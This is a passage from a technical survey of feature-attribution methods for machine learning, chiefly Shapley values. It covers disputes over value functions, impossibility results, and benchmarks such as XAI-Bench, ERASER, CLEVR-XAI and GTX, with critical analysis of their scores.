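|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, Shapley sampling values | Conditional | Interventional |
| Quantitative Input Influence, Tree SHAP with background data | Interventional | Interventional |
| Original Tree SHAP | Conditional | Conditional |

The last row needs a qualification. A decision tree that computes f has a single split, on x₁. If only x₂ is known, the original Tree SHAP averages both branches to get 0.5, so it attributes 0.5 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, just as the interventional methods do. Kumar and colleagues explain that the algorithm can't credit a variable that the trees don't use, because the trees hold no information about how that variable is distributed. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) reports an email in which Lundberg said the algorithm implicitly assumes that the features follow a distribution generated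 by the tree itself.

Even "interventional" Shapley values can be calculated in more than one way. Kernel SHAP draws all the absent features from the same row of data, which preserves the correlations among them. Quantitative Input Influence draws each one separately. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the difference with a model that multiplies two binary features, one a copy of the other. The model's average output is 0.5 on the real data and 0.25 when the features are drawn separately. At (1, 1), each feature's attribution is 0.25 with same-row draws and 0.375 with separate draws.

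*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "interventional" in yet another sense, for absent values that follow the causal structure of the data once the known features are set. If smoking causes lung damage, setting smoking to "yes" would then also change the value for lung damage, whereas Kernel SHAP would leave it unchanged. The term "marginal" avoids this ambiguity, and *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional Shapley values, reports that researchers now often use it.

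### The dispute over the copied feature

Sundararajan and Najmi think x₂ should get nothing. They require an attribution method to satisfy the Dummy axiom, under which a feature gets zero if changing it never changes the model's output. They worry that conditional Shapley values could mislead an auditor. If a lender keeps a protected attribute out of its model, the attribute may still get a large attribution because it is correlated with other features, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the model uses it. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. The model did not use seven of its ten features, but the conditional method gave credit to all seven.

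They also claim that conditional values break Linearity, the requirement that the attributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of their separate attributions. Their example is less convincing, because the discrepancy comes from changing the list of features between calculations. It explains y² as a function of y alone and x as a function of x alone, then explains y² + x as a function of both. If both x and y can receive credit in every calculation, y gets 11.25 from the first model, 2 from the second and 13.25 from their sum, as Linearity requires.

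Sundararajan and Najmi recommend a single baseline, and they prove that the resulting method, baseline Shapley, is the only one that satisfies a longer list of properties that includes Dummy. But they prove a similar theorem for Integrated Gradients that replaces one property with another. For the function (x₁ + x₂)³, with a baseline of zero and an input of (5, 1), baseline Shapley gives attributions of 170 and 46, while Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36.

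The baseline is also a choice. If a loan applicant can't change her age, the explainer can use her own age in the baseline, so that age gets no attribution and the explanation covers only things she could change. This flexibility is useful, but two people who choose different baselines can get different attributions for the same decision. In the copied-feature model, a baseline of (1, 1) would give both features zero attribution.

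Janzing and colleagues also favour giving x₂ zero attribution, for a causal reason. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output and ask what happens when someone sets one input by hand. Setting x₂ does not change x₁, even if the two always match in the world, so the other inputs should keep their ordinary distribution, as they do in the interventional value function. On this view, the independence assumption in SHAP's software already gives the right value function, rather than an approximation to it, so more accurate conditional estimators do not improve the attributions.

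Under the conditional value function v, x₂ gets an attribution of 0.25 even though f ignores it. This is consistent with the Shapley guarantee that a player who contributes nothing gets zero, because the guarantee applies to v, and v changes when x₂ becomes known.

Janzing and colleagues disagree with Sundararajan and Najmi about symmetry. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, where the features are independent and have different averages, and both equal 2 in the input being explained. Averaging over the data gives them different attributions even though they play the same role in the model. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure. Janzing and colleagues find it sensible, because the value farther from its average contributes more to the difference between the output and the average output. Their view seems right for anyone who wants to know why a prediction is unusual.

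Interventional values also have a serious drawback, because they depend on how the model behaves on inputs that never occur. Suppose the model is f = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂). Because x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, the model's output on every real case is still x₁. But the interventional calculation combines x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0, where the output is 11, and the attributions at (1, 1) become 5.5 and −5. These describe the formula correctly, since the output would change if one feature changed without the other, but they would badly mislead someone who wanted to know what drives the model's predictions in use. The conditional attributions stay at 0.25 each.

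Kumar and colleagues give a more realistic case, in which an engineer adds a feature equal to the product of two others. Changing the original features without updating their product creates an input unlike any in the training data. They also cite Slack and colleagues, who showed that a dishonest developer can exploit such inputs. The developer builds a model that discriminates on realistic inputs but behaves fairly on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP generates, so the attributions don't reveal the discrimination.

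But Kumar and colleagues don't think conditional values solve the problem, because they depend on which features are included as players. Suppose a model returns 1 only when two independent binary features A and B are both 1, and each is 1 half of the time. When both are 1, each gets a conditional attribution of 0.375. Adding C, an exact copy of B, doesn't change the model's predictions, but it raises A's attribution to about 0.417 and leaves B and C with about 0.167 each.

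| Players | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.375 | 0.375 | – |
| A, B and C | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

Listing the same information twice lowers the combined share of B and C from 0.375 to 0.333 and raises A's. If B were a sensitive attribute and C a harmless-looking proxy, two fairness audits of the same function would disagree if one listed both features and the other listed only one. Causal knowledge can settle some of these cases, for instance when features are always added after their causes, but Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation. They advise against Shapley explanations outside narrow settings with a clear interpretation.

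Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), including Lundberg and Lee, replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither value function is flawed and that the right one depends on the application. Interventional values suit someone who wants to understand a particular model, while conditional values suit someone using a model to learn about the world. Conditional values spread credit between correlated features. For the linear model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with features that average zero, the interventional attributions are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, the conditional attributions are 1, 2.25 and 2.75. As the correlation approaches 1, the last two both approach 2.5.

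Chen and colleagues tested the two approaches on two tasks. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because the log odds in a logistic regression are linear in the features, so setting a feature to its average subtracts exactly its interventional Shapley value from the log odds. The experiment confirms that these values describe the model, but it doesn't show that a real applicant could change one feature without changing the others.

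The second task used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response by summing their measurements and adding noise. They then fitted a lasso, which tends to select only one feature from a correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes at each position in the ranking than interventional values did. A plausible reason is that the lasso may have picked a gene's correlated neighbour instead, and conditional values share the credit between the two. Replacing the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated genes, also improved the interventional ranking, so changing the model can sometimes serve as an alternative to changing the value function.

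The distinction Chen and colleagues draw is the most useful outcome of the dispute for benchmarks. The 40 genes are a reference for what produced the labels, and an explainer that describes the lasso accurately can score poorly against it. But their reply doesn't answer all of Kumar and colleagues' critique. Someone with good reason to choose conditional values must still decide whether to list C.

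Researchers still disagree about which version should be the default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites an argument that only this version is consistent with the axioms of probability, and *InstaSHAP* argues that the alternatives overemphasise a model's algebra at the expense of its statistical structure. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) instead uses both versions in its fairness test, on four prediction tasks from US census data. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, both versions can give credit to suppressor variables, so neither satisfies researchers who want those variables to get none.

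### Relevance as a logical guarantee

The copied feature causes a problem because the features are dependent. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva argued in 2023 that Shapley values can be misleading even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact.

They use a logical definition of relevance. A set of features explains a prediction if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. The explanation is irreducible if removing any feature from the set breaks that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

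A model with two independent binary features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, is enough to show the conflict.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 |

At (1, 1), knowing that x₁ is 1 guarantees an output of 1, but knowing that x₂ is 1 doesn't, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant. Yet the Shapley attribution is zero for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂. With neither feature known, the average output is 1.5. If x₁ is revealed first, the average falls by 0.5, and revealing x₂ then changes nothing. If x₂ is revealed first, the average falls by 1, and revealing x₁ then raises it by 0.5. Averaged over the two orders, the effects of x₁ cancel and those of x₂ come to −0.5.

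*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that irrelevant features can get credit, relevant ones can get none, and both can happen in the same prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in boolean functions (which return only true or false) with any number of variables. Neither result shows how often these failures happen in models that people train, and the second paper leaves the distribution of such functions to future research.

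Whether the scores are misleading depends on the question. The −0.5 for x₂ is wrong if the question is what guaranteed the output, but reasonable if the question is why the output is below average, because learning that x₂ is 1 rules out the output of 4. The zero for x₁ is harder to defend for either question, since most people would take it to mean that x₁ had no effect.

Huang and Marques-Silva at first proposed replacing Shapley values with a measure that respects logical relevance. Marques-Silva and others later kept Shapley's formula and attributed the problem to the value function. One replacement value function sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the output and to 0 if they don't. In the example, v is 1 whenever x₁ is known and 0 otherwise, so x₁ gets an attribution of 1 and x₂ gets 0. Irrelevant features always get 0, because a feature can raise this v only if it belongs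 to some irreducible explanation. But the attributions no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, and they can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. For a model with continuous outputs, someone must also decide how close two outputs have to be to count as the same.

### What an exact attribution cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that even an exact attribution can be no better than a guess at predicting what would happen if a feature changed. People often read attributions as predictions of this kind.

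The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. The main examples are Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Completeness is local accuracy with the base value set to a baseline output or the average output over a baseline distribution. Linearity is the requirement about sums of models that Sundararajan and Najmi also use. The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of models, one that includes models that behave the same near an input but very differently elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

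A model with one feature shows why the result holds. Suppose a credit model uses only income, and returns 0.6 for one applicant and 0.4 on average. Any complete method must give income an attribution of +0.2. But the score could be rising or falling with income at this applicant's income, and a flexible model can fit either shape with the same output and average. So you can't tell from the +0.2 whether a small pay rise would raise the score. The same ambiguity affects every feature in a model that adds up separate functions of many features, because each feature's interventional Shapley value depends only on that feature's own function.

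Bilodeau and colleagues state the result for a test that uses the attributions to answer a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near the input. The test's sensitivity is its chance of answering yes when the answer is yes, and its specificity is its chance of answering no when the answer is no, each measured on the model where that chance is lowest. Under the theorem's conditions, the two add up to at most 1, the same total as tossing a coin and ignoring the attributions. The result applies to detecting spurious features and to recourse, which means finding a change that would turn a rejection into an acceptance.

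Linear models fall outside the theorem because their behaviour near one input determines their behaviour everywhere. For these models, dividing a feature's interventional Shapley value by the difference between the feature's value and its average gives the feature's coefficient, unless that difference is zero.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that any such test will fail on some models in a rich class, but not how often attributions mislead on the models people actually train. The +0.2 is still correct, because the applicant's score is 0.2 above average. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy completeness and linearity, and the theorem concerns what users can't infer as a result. Sarpong and Commey make a different claim when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

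Someone who wants to know whether a higher income would raise the score can enter a higher income and run the model again instead of computing an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues find that once the task is defined this concretely, repeated model evaluations can do better than many complex attribution methods. The number of evaluations grows with the number of features and combinations of interest, so a vague question such as "what matters here?" still requires many evaluations.

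In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that if two features are collinear, meaning that one nearly determines the other, the order in which an explainer ranks them is effectively random. The copied-feature model suggests why. One training run might produce a model that uses x₁ and the next a model that uses x₂, with identical predictions and reversed interventional attributions. They propose averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models. They checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. This should catch mistakes in the derivations, but it can't show that the definitions match what users need from a ranking.

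### XAI-Bench and reference Shapley values

Once someone has chosen a value function, each feature has a correct Shapley value, and it makes sense to ask how close an explainer gets. This is hard to check for conditional values on real data, because nobody knows the conditional distributions. Estimating them directly from the training data can fail badly. If no two patients share an exact value for any feature, then fixing one feature at a patient's value leaves only that patient in the data, and the first feature in every ordering gets all the credit. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that every feature then gets the same attribution, whatever the model does. This is an estimation error, and it would occur even if conditional values were the right target.

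*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) avoids the difficulty by using synthetic data. Its benchmark, XAI-Bench, draws features from distributions whose conditional distributions are known, such as the multivariate normal. For example, if two jointly normal features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, then given that one equals 1, the other has mean ρ and variance 1 − ρ². A similar formula covers any number of features.

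The benchmark can draw the features absent from a subset S from the right distribution, run the trained model on the completed inputs and average the outputs to get v(S). Repeating this for all 2^D subsets of D features gives reference Shapley values. The distribution is exact, but for a complicated model the averages depend on how many samples the researcher draws. The reference values describe the trained model, so using them doesn't require assuming that the model learned the rule that produced the labels.

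XAI-Bench scores an explainer with GT-Shapley, the Pearson correlation between the explainer's attributions and the reference values. The table gives the results for a neural network trained on artificial data with ρ = 0.5, and for decision trees trained on simulated versions of wine-quality and forest-fire datasets. Liu and colleagues generated the simulated features to match the correlations in the real data.

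| Explainer | Artificial data | Simulated wine | Simulated fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.945 | – |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.825 | 0.870 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.745 | 0.779 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.685 | 0.804 |
| L2X | −0.014 | −0.108 | 0.031 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | −0.064 | 0.105 |
| Random weights | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.012 |

SHAPR's lead over SHAP partly reflects the choice of reference. XAI-Bench uses conditional Shapley values as its reference by default, and SHAPR estimates those values. SHAP assumes independent features, so it would fall short of a perfect score even with no estimation error. In the linear model, the exact interventional values of 1, 2 and 3 have a correlation of only 0.97 with the conditional values of 1, 2.25 and 2.75. SHAP's score of 0.810 combines this kind of mismatch with any sampling error. XAI-Bench also offers an interventional reference, and scoring an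 explainer against both references would help separate the mismatch from the sampling error.

Attributions can also be wrong despite a high correlation with the ground truth. Doubling every attribution would not change the correlation, but the attributions would then add up to the wrong total.

Liu and colleagues report that explainers generally become less faithful as features become more correlated, with LIME's score falling by up to about 90% when ρ reaches 0.99. Their faithfulness metric compares each attribution with the change in output when one feature is removed and its value is inferred from the others. For copied features, that change is zero because the remaining copy supplies the missing value. In the opening example, removing either x₁ or x₂ leaves the output at 1. Some of the decline may therefore come from the metric, since removing a feature changes the output less as correlation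 rises.

The choice of metric also changes which explainer looks best. The explainer breakDown, which adds features greedily in order of their effect, has the lowest GT-Shapley score on the artificial data but the highest monotonicity score. Liu and colleagues describe monotonicity as checking whether adding features in order of attribution produces successively smaller changes in output. The differences on this metric are small, though, with breakDown scoring 0.562 and random weights 0.525.

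Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) ran five explainers on XAI-Bench and found that MAPLE, which fits a local linear model, outperformed Shapley-based methods when features were highly correlated. Correlation affected explanation quality more than the choice of explainer did. Performance also fell as the number of features grew, especially for LIME, and exact methods became infeasible beyond ten features.

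## Benchmarks built on annotated text and images

XAI-Bench computes its reference from the trained model. Most benchmarks for text and images use annotations of the data instead, which researchers can collect once and reuse to score explainers on any number of models. The scores therefore depend on the annotators' instructions and on what they marked.

### ERASER

DeYoung and colleagues assembled ERASER, a widely used text benchmark, from seven existing datasets. Each example has a label and at least one rationale, a passage that someone marked as support for the label.

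| Dataset | Task | Examples | Average tokens | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment raise, lower or not change an outcome in a clinical trial? | 9,889 | 4,761 | – |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia passage | 10,671 | 3,583 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Is the review positive or negative? | 2,000 | 774 | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Do the source texts support or refute a claim? | 110,190 | 327 | 0.85 |
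| MultiRC | Is a proposed answer right, given several sentences of text? | 32,091 | 303 | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Answer a multiple-choice question about everyday knowledge | 10,917 | 28 | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 944,816 | 16 | 0.74 |

A rationale is sufficient if it justifies the label by itself, and comprehensive if it includes all the evidence for the label. If a review calls a film dreadful in four places, an annotator who only has to justify the label "negative" may mark just the first. An explainer that highlights the second then loses precision even though it found real evidence. DeYoung and colleagues regard the rationales in FEVER, MultiRC, CoS-E and e-SNLI as more or less comprehensive. For the other three datasets, they paid annotators to mark all the evidence in at least part of the test data.

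Cohen's κ, in the last column, measures how much annotators agree beyond chance. It equals (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the share of tokens on which two people agree and c is the share expected by chance. Suppose two people each mark 20 words of a 100-word review and have 15 in common. They agree on 90 words, 15 that both marked and 75 that neither did. Chance would give 68, so κ is 0.22/0.32, or about 0.69. That is close to the value for Movie Reviews, yet a quarter of the words each person marked were not marked by the other.

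The κ values in the table are probably a little high. For BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with the majority vote of a group of two or three that included the same annotator. The highest value, for FEVER, comes from only 24 documents. Evidence Inference has no κ value because doctors marked the evidence only once.

To test explainers, DeYoung and colleagues trained a classifier on each dataset and ranked the tokens by the classifier's attention weights, by plain gradients, and by LIME. Attention weights set how much each token contributes to the average the network uses to make its prediction. They did not test a Shapley-based explainer. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, and the last column gives the average score of ten random rankings.

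| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 |

Attention has the highest score on five of the seven datasets, which DeYoung and colleagues read as a sign that it agrees better with human rationales. However, its two largest leads, on Evidence Inference and BoolQ, look suspicious. If every token gets the same score, the precision-recall curve has only two end points, and joining them with a straight line gives an area of (1 + s)/2, where s is the share of tokens that annotators marked. With the random scores as estimates of s, the area would be about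 0.51 for Evidence Inference and 0.54 for BoolQ, close to attention's scores. Attention may therefore have barely distinguished between tokens in these very long documents, and its scores on them may be an artefact of the calculation.

Results on the other five datasets were modest. On Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, the best explainer beat a random ranking by about 0.16. On CoS-E, attention beat it by 0.01, while gradients and LIME did worse than random. The order of the three explainers also changed between datasets, with LIME first on e-SNLI and last on Movie Reviews.

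These results are now mainly of historical interest, because they are weak evidence of how well explainers would do on today's large language models. The classifiers combined LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in sequence, with BERT, a language model from 2018, or with even older word vectors where documents were too long for BERT.

DeYoung and colleagues also tested models that select text before they classify it. The first stage picks out some tokens and the second stage sees only those, so it is clear which tokens the second stage could use. One such design reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.917 on the e-SNLI labels when trained on both the rationales and the labels, and 0.903 when trained on the labels alone. Its agreement with the annotators, measured by matching passages, was 0.693 with the rationales and 0.261 without them. Two models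 can therefore predict about equally well while selecting quite different words.

On Movie Reviews, which version of this design agreed better with people depended on the score used. The version trained on rationales scored higher than the other on matched passages (0.124 against 0.012, with an IoU threshold of 0.5) but lower on individual tokens (0.285 against 0.322). A likely reason is that the other version picked scattered words, many of which lay inside marked passages without covering half of any one passage.

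### What annotators are asked to mark

ERASER's datasets follow different annotation rules. In e-SNLI, for example, annotators had to highlight words in both sentences if the two contradicted each other, but could highlight words only in the second if the pair was neutral, meaning neither entailment nor contradiction. An explainer that highlights the first sentence of a neutral pair therefore loses points even if the model relied on that sentence.

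Chiang and Lee (2022) found in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* that none of the seven datasets came with full details of both the annotators' qualifications and their instructions. To see whether these details matter, they used Amazon Mechanical Turk to collect new annotations for 100 questions from CoS-E and 100 sentences from SST-2, a collection of short film-review extracts. Three people annotated each item.

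The quality of the annotations depended heavily on who made them. Workers on the platform have an approval rate, the share of their past tasks that clients accepted. Among workers with a rate above 80%, about 17% of the CoS-E annotations had no marked words, even though the instructions warned that Chiang and Lee would reject such work. Above 95%, the figure was about 1.7%. But some workers at every level marked only the first word, or marked stop words (common words such as "the" and "is") seemingly at random, and Amazon's "Master" qualification did not exclude them. Chiang and Lee eventually ran a trial task and picked reliable annotators by hand. This is sensible, but it makes the reference depend partly on their own idea of a valid annotation.

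They then gave these annotators seven versions of the instructions. Four were vague requests to mark words or parts that "support" the label or are "critical for predicting" it. Two added worked examples, one marking only key words and the other marking whole phrases. The last asked annotators to mark each word whose removal would lower the reader's confidence in the label. On SST-2, people marked 21% of the words under the removal instruction and 45% with the phrase examples. Annotators agreed with each other most under the removal instruction, and worked examples did not improve agreement.

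To score explainers against each version, Chiang and Lee fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 and took as many top-ranked words from each explainer as the annotators had marked on average. They then calculated κ between these words and each annotator's, and kept the highest of the three values. The table gives the averages for three versions of the instructions. (SmoothGrad averages gradients over copies of the input with added noise.)

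| Explainer | Words that support the label | Words whose removal lowers confidence | Examples with whole phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Occlusion | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Integrated Gradients ranks first under the removal instruction and third under the other two, on the same sentences and the same model. A single set of annotations would not have revealed this difference. Occlusion scores a word by removing it, which is almost exactly what annotators are told to imagine under the removal instruction. Surprisingly, it scored only 0.02 higher under that instruction than under the "support" instruction and stayed well behind the gradient methods.

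With only 100 sentences, small differences between the scores mean little, and taking the best of three annotators raises all the scores. Chiang and Lee did not test SHAP. They found that most of the SST-2 patterns did not recur on CoS-E. They suggest that its short questions leave less room for disagreement, and that the model's low accuracy of 48.5% limited how well explainers could do.

### Outlines on X-rays and photographs

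Outlines on images have similar problems, and they were often drawn for a purpose other than explanation. The original pointing game, for instance, used object locations from existing photo collections as its references. With medical images, the annotators are at least experts in the evidence.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven explainers with radiologists at locating ten common conditions. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* reports that all seven consistently did worse than the radiologists. Including radiologists is a strength of the design because their score sets a realistic target. Two experts rarely draw the same outline around a diseased area, so a perfect score is unrealistic.

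The study looked most closely at Grad-CAM, an explainer that builds its heatmap from a late layer of an image network. Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the radiologists on conditions that were small or had complex shapes. This may be partly because a late layer divides the image into a coarse grid, which would blur a small nodule even if the network had responded to the right spot. Grad-CAM also located conditions better when the model was more confident. This is a drawback in clinical use, because a doctor has most reason to check the heatmap when the model is unsure.

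*XAI Benchmark for Visual Explanation* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) covers a broader range of images. Its eight annotated datasets include natural and urban scenes, medical scans and prohibited items in luggage scans. They range in size from 281 scans with pancreatic tumours to more than a million luggage images. For some datasets, people marked the regions they would use to classify the image. For the pet photographs and one set of everyday objects, the benchmark instead uses the outline of the whole animal or object.

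They tested explainers on four of the datasets, none of them medical, and concluded that RISE did best on most of them. RISE hides random parts of an image many times and credits the pixels that were visible when the model's score was high. The pet photographs show why this conclusion should be treated with caution.

| Explainer | IoU | Precision | Recall | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
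| Integrated Gradients | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.34 |

RISE has the highest IoU of all the explainers tested on these photographs and the lowest score in the pointing game. Its recall of almost 1 and precision of 0.31 mean that the region it highlighted covered nearly the whole animal and was roughly three times as large. If the animals fill about a third of a typical photograph, highlighting every pixel would score just as well. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, has the lowest IoU and the highest pointing-game score. Which method is better depends on whether the user wants an outline of the animal or a place to look first.

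Zhang and colleagues did not include SHAP. Their comparison also mixes models, since one of the "explainers" is the attention map of a vision transformer, while the others explain a ResNet-18, a different type of image network. They also warn that in one of the datasets they did not test, the scans with and without pancreatic tumours came from different sources, so a classifier could learn to tell the sources apart, as the pneumonia classifier did with hospitals.

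An outline also treats all parts of an object as equally important, which people generally don't. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, asked ten people to mark each of 1,100 images and 400 documents, then weighted every pixel or word by how many people had marked it. In images of living things, the annotators tended to mark the face. Mohseni and colleagues trimmed the marks to the object's exact outline. This removes strays from an unsteady hand, but it also excludes context, so the water around a boat can never count as evidence.

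Mohseni and colleagues scored Grad-CAM heatmaps for 100 pictures of cats and dogs against both weighted marks and plain outlines, and asked 200 people to rate the same heatmaps. The scores from the weighted marks predicted the ratings better, but only moderately, with a correlation of 0.43 compared with 0.27 for the outlines. Raters penalized a heatmap more for missing part of the animal than for spilling into the background. They also rated LIME's blocky heatmaps differently from Grad-CAM's smooth ones, and the scores against the annotations did not explain the difference. The study did not test SHAP.

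### Exact masks from a rendering program

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) avoids disputes over where an annotator drew a boundary by using CLEVR, a visual question answering task with computer-generated scenes of simple shapes and questions such as "What colour is the small cube?" The program that renders each scene records which pixels belong to which object, so it can supply an exact mask of the object that a question concerns.

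Two questions about the same CLEVR picture may concern different objects and so have different masks. This makes the test more selective than one based on photographs with a single subject, where an explainer can score well by highlighting whatever stands out from the background. In a scene with several objects, the same strategy would put most of the highlighting outside the mask.

Even an exact mask depends on a decision about which objects to include. To answer "What colour is the cube to the left of the sphere?", a network has to find both the cube and the sphere, so with a mask of the cube alone, credit to the sphere would be wrongly counted as an error. A mask of every object would avoid this problem, but credit to irrelevant objects would then count as correct.

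Researchers also have to turn the attributions into a heatmap. A colour image has red, green and blue values for each pixel, and many explainers give each value its own attribution. Combining these into one score per pixel is called pooling. If a pixel's attributions are 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, adding them gives a score of 0, but adding their squares gives 0.42. The choice of pooling method can therefore change how the pixels are ranked, even when the attributions stay the same.

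Masks of this kind are arguably more trustworthy than a radiologist's outline. If shapes, colours and positions vary independently from scene to scene, the background contains no information about the colour of a cube, so a network that answers thousands of such questions correctly must be getting the colour from the cube itself. The argument is weaker for questions with few possible answers, where a network can often guess right, and it does not apply to questions that the network gets wrong.

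Arras and colleagues compared ten explainers on this testbed, and some of their results contradicted the conclusions of earlier comparative studies. This is perhaps not surprising, given how much the mask and the pooling can matter.

### Attack logs and factory defects

In data other than photographs and ordinary text, the cause of a label is sometimes recorded. *GTX* (Ji, Xue and colleagues, 2023) uses sensor readings from three industrial testbeds, one for power generation and two for water, where engineers staged cyber and physical attacks. The logs show which equipment each attack targeted and when it began and ended. Each reading is labeled "normal" or "attacked", and the reference is the set of sensors or controls under attack, typically one or two out of 51 to 127. *GTX* also uses photographs of manufactured goods with outlined defects, and questions about Wikipedia articles with the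 answer marked in the text.

GTX is one of the few annotated collections on which researchers have scored SHAP. The table gives two error rates for each explainer: the share of unmarked features it flagged and the share of marked features it missed. The models are LSTMs for the sensor data, the image network FastFlow for the defects, and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, for the articles.

| Data | Gradients | Integrated Gradients | LIME | SHAP |
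|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power generation | 0.06 / 0.87 | 0.01 / 0.89 | 0.19 / 0.74 | 0.53 / 0.48 |
| Water treatment | 0.31 / 0.66 | 0.53 / 0.66 | 0.37 / 0.63 | 0.53 / 0.51 |
| Water distribution | 0.31 / 0.46 | 0.33 / 0.71 | 0.44 / 0.55 | 0.18 / 0.79 |
| Product defects | 0.14 / 0.79 | 0.10 / 0.85 | 0.28 / 0.57 | 0.18 / 0.73 |
| Wikipedia questions | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 1.00 |

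Ji and colleagues emphasise how many marked features the explainers missed. It is more revealing to add the share of marked features missed to the share of unmarked features wrongly flagged. Flagging 30% of the features at random will miss 70% of the marked ones and wrongly flag 30% of the unmarked ones, so the two rates add up to 1, as they do for any other percentage. SHAP's rates add up to between 0.91 and 1.04, about what random flagging would give. The lowest total in the table is 0.77, for gradients on the water distribution data.

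These results can't all be attributed to the explainers. Ji and colleagues trained every model for only five epochs and say that tuning was not their main aim, so the models may not have learned to detect the attacks well. When they replaced the LSTM for water treatment with a logistic regression, gradients missed half of the attacked features but wrongly flagged only 3% of the rest, a total of 0.53. An attack on one valve can also disturb readings further along the pipe. If a model correctly detects the attack from those readings alone, an explainer that describes the model accurately will miss the valve.

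Another concern is how Ji and colleagues chose the cut-offs for flagging features. They maximised the F1 score, and report an F1 of 0.96 for gradients on the power generation data. This can't be the F1 for marked features, because gradients found only 13% of them, which limits F1 to 0.23 even with perfect precision. It may instead be the F1 for unmarked features, which are much more numerous. If so, maximising it would have favoured cut-offs that flag very few features, and the scoring would have caused some of the misses.

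### People's ratings of recent explanations

The image networks and text classifiers in these benchmarks are mostly several generations old. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of models, including vision transformers and CLIP, which matches images with text. It also replaces the mask with human ratings. Twenty-four trained participants answered up to six questions about each explanation on a five-point scale, giving about 633,000 ratings of 20 explainers across 1,000 images. One question was whether the explanation is consistent with how the participant would explain the predicted class. Because this question refers to the predicted class instead of the correct label, participants can also judge explanations of wrong predictions.

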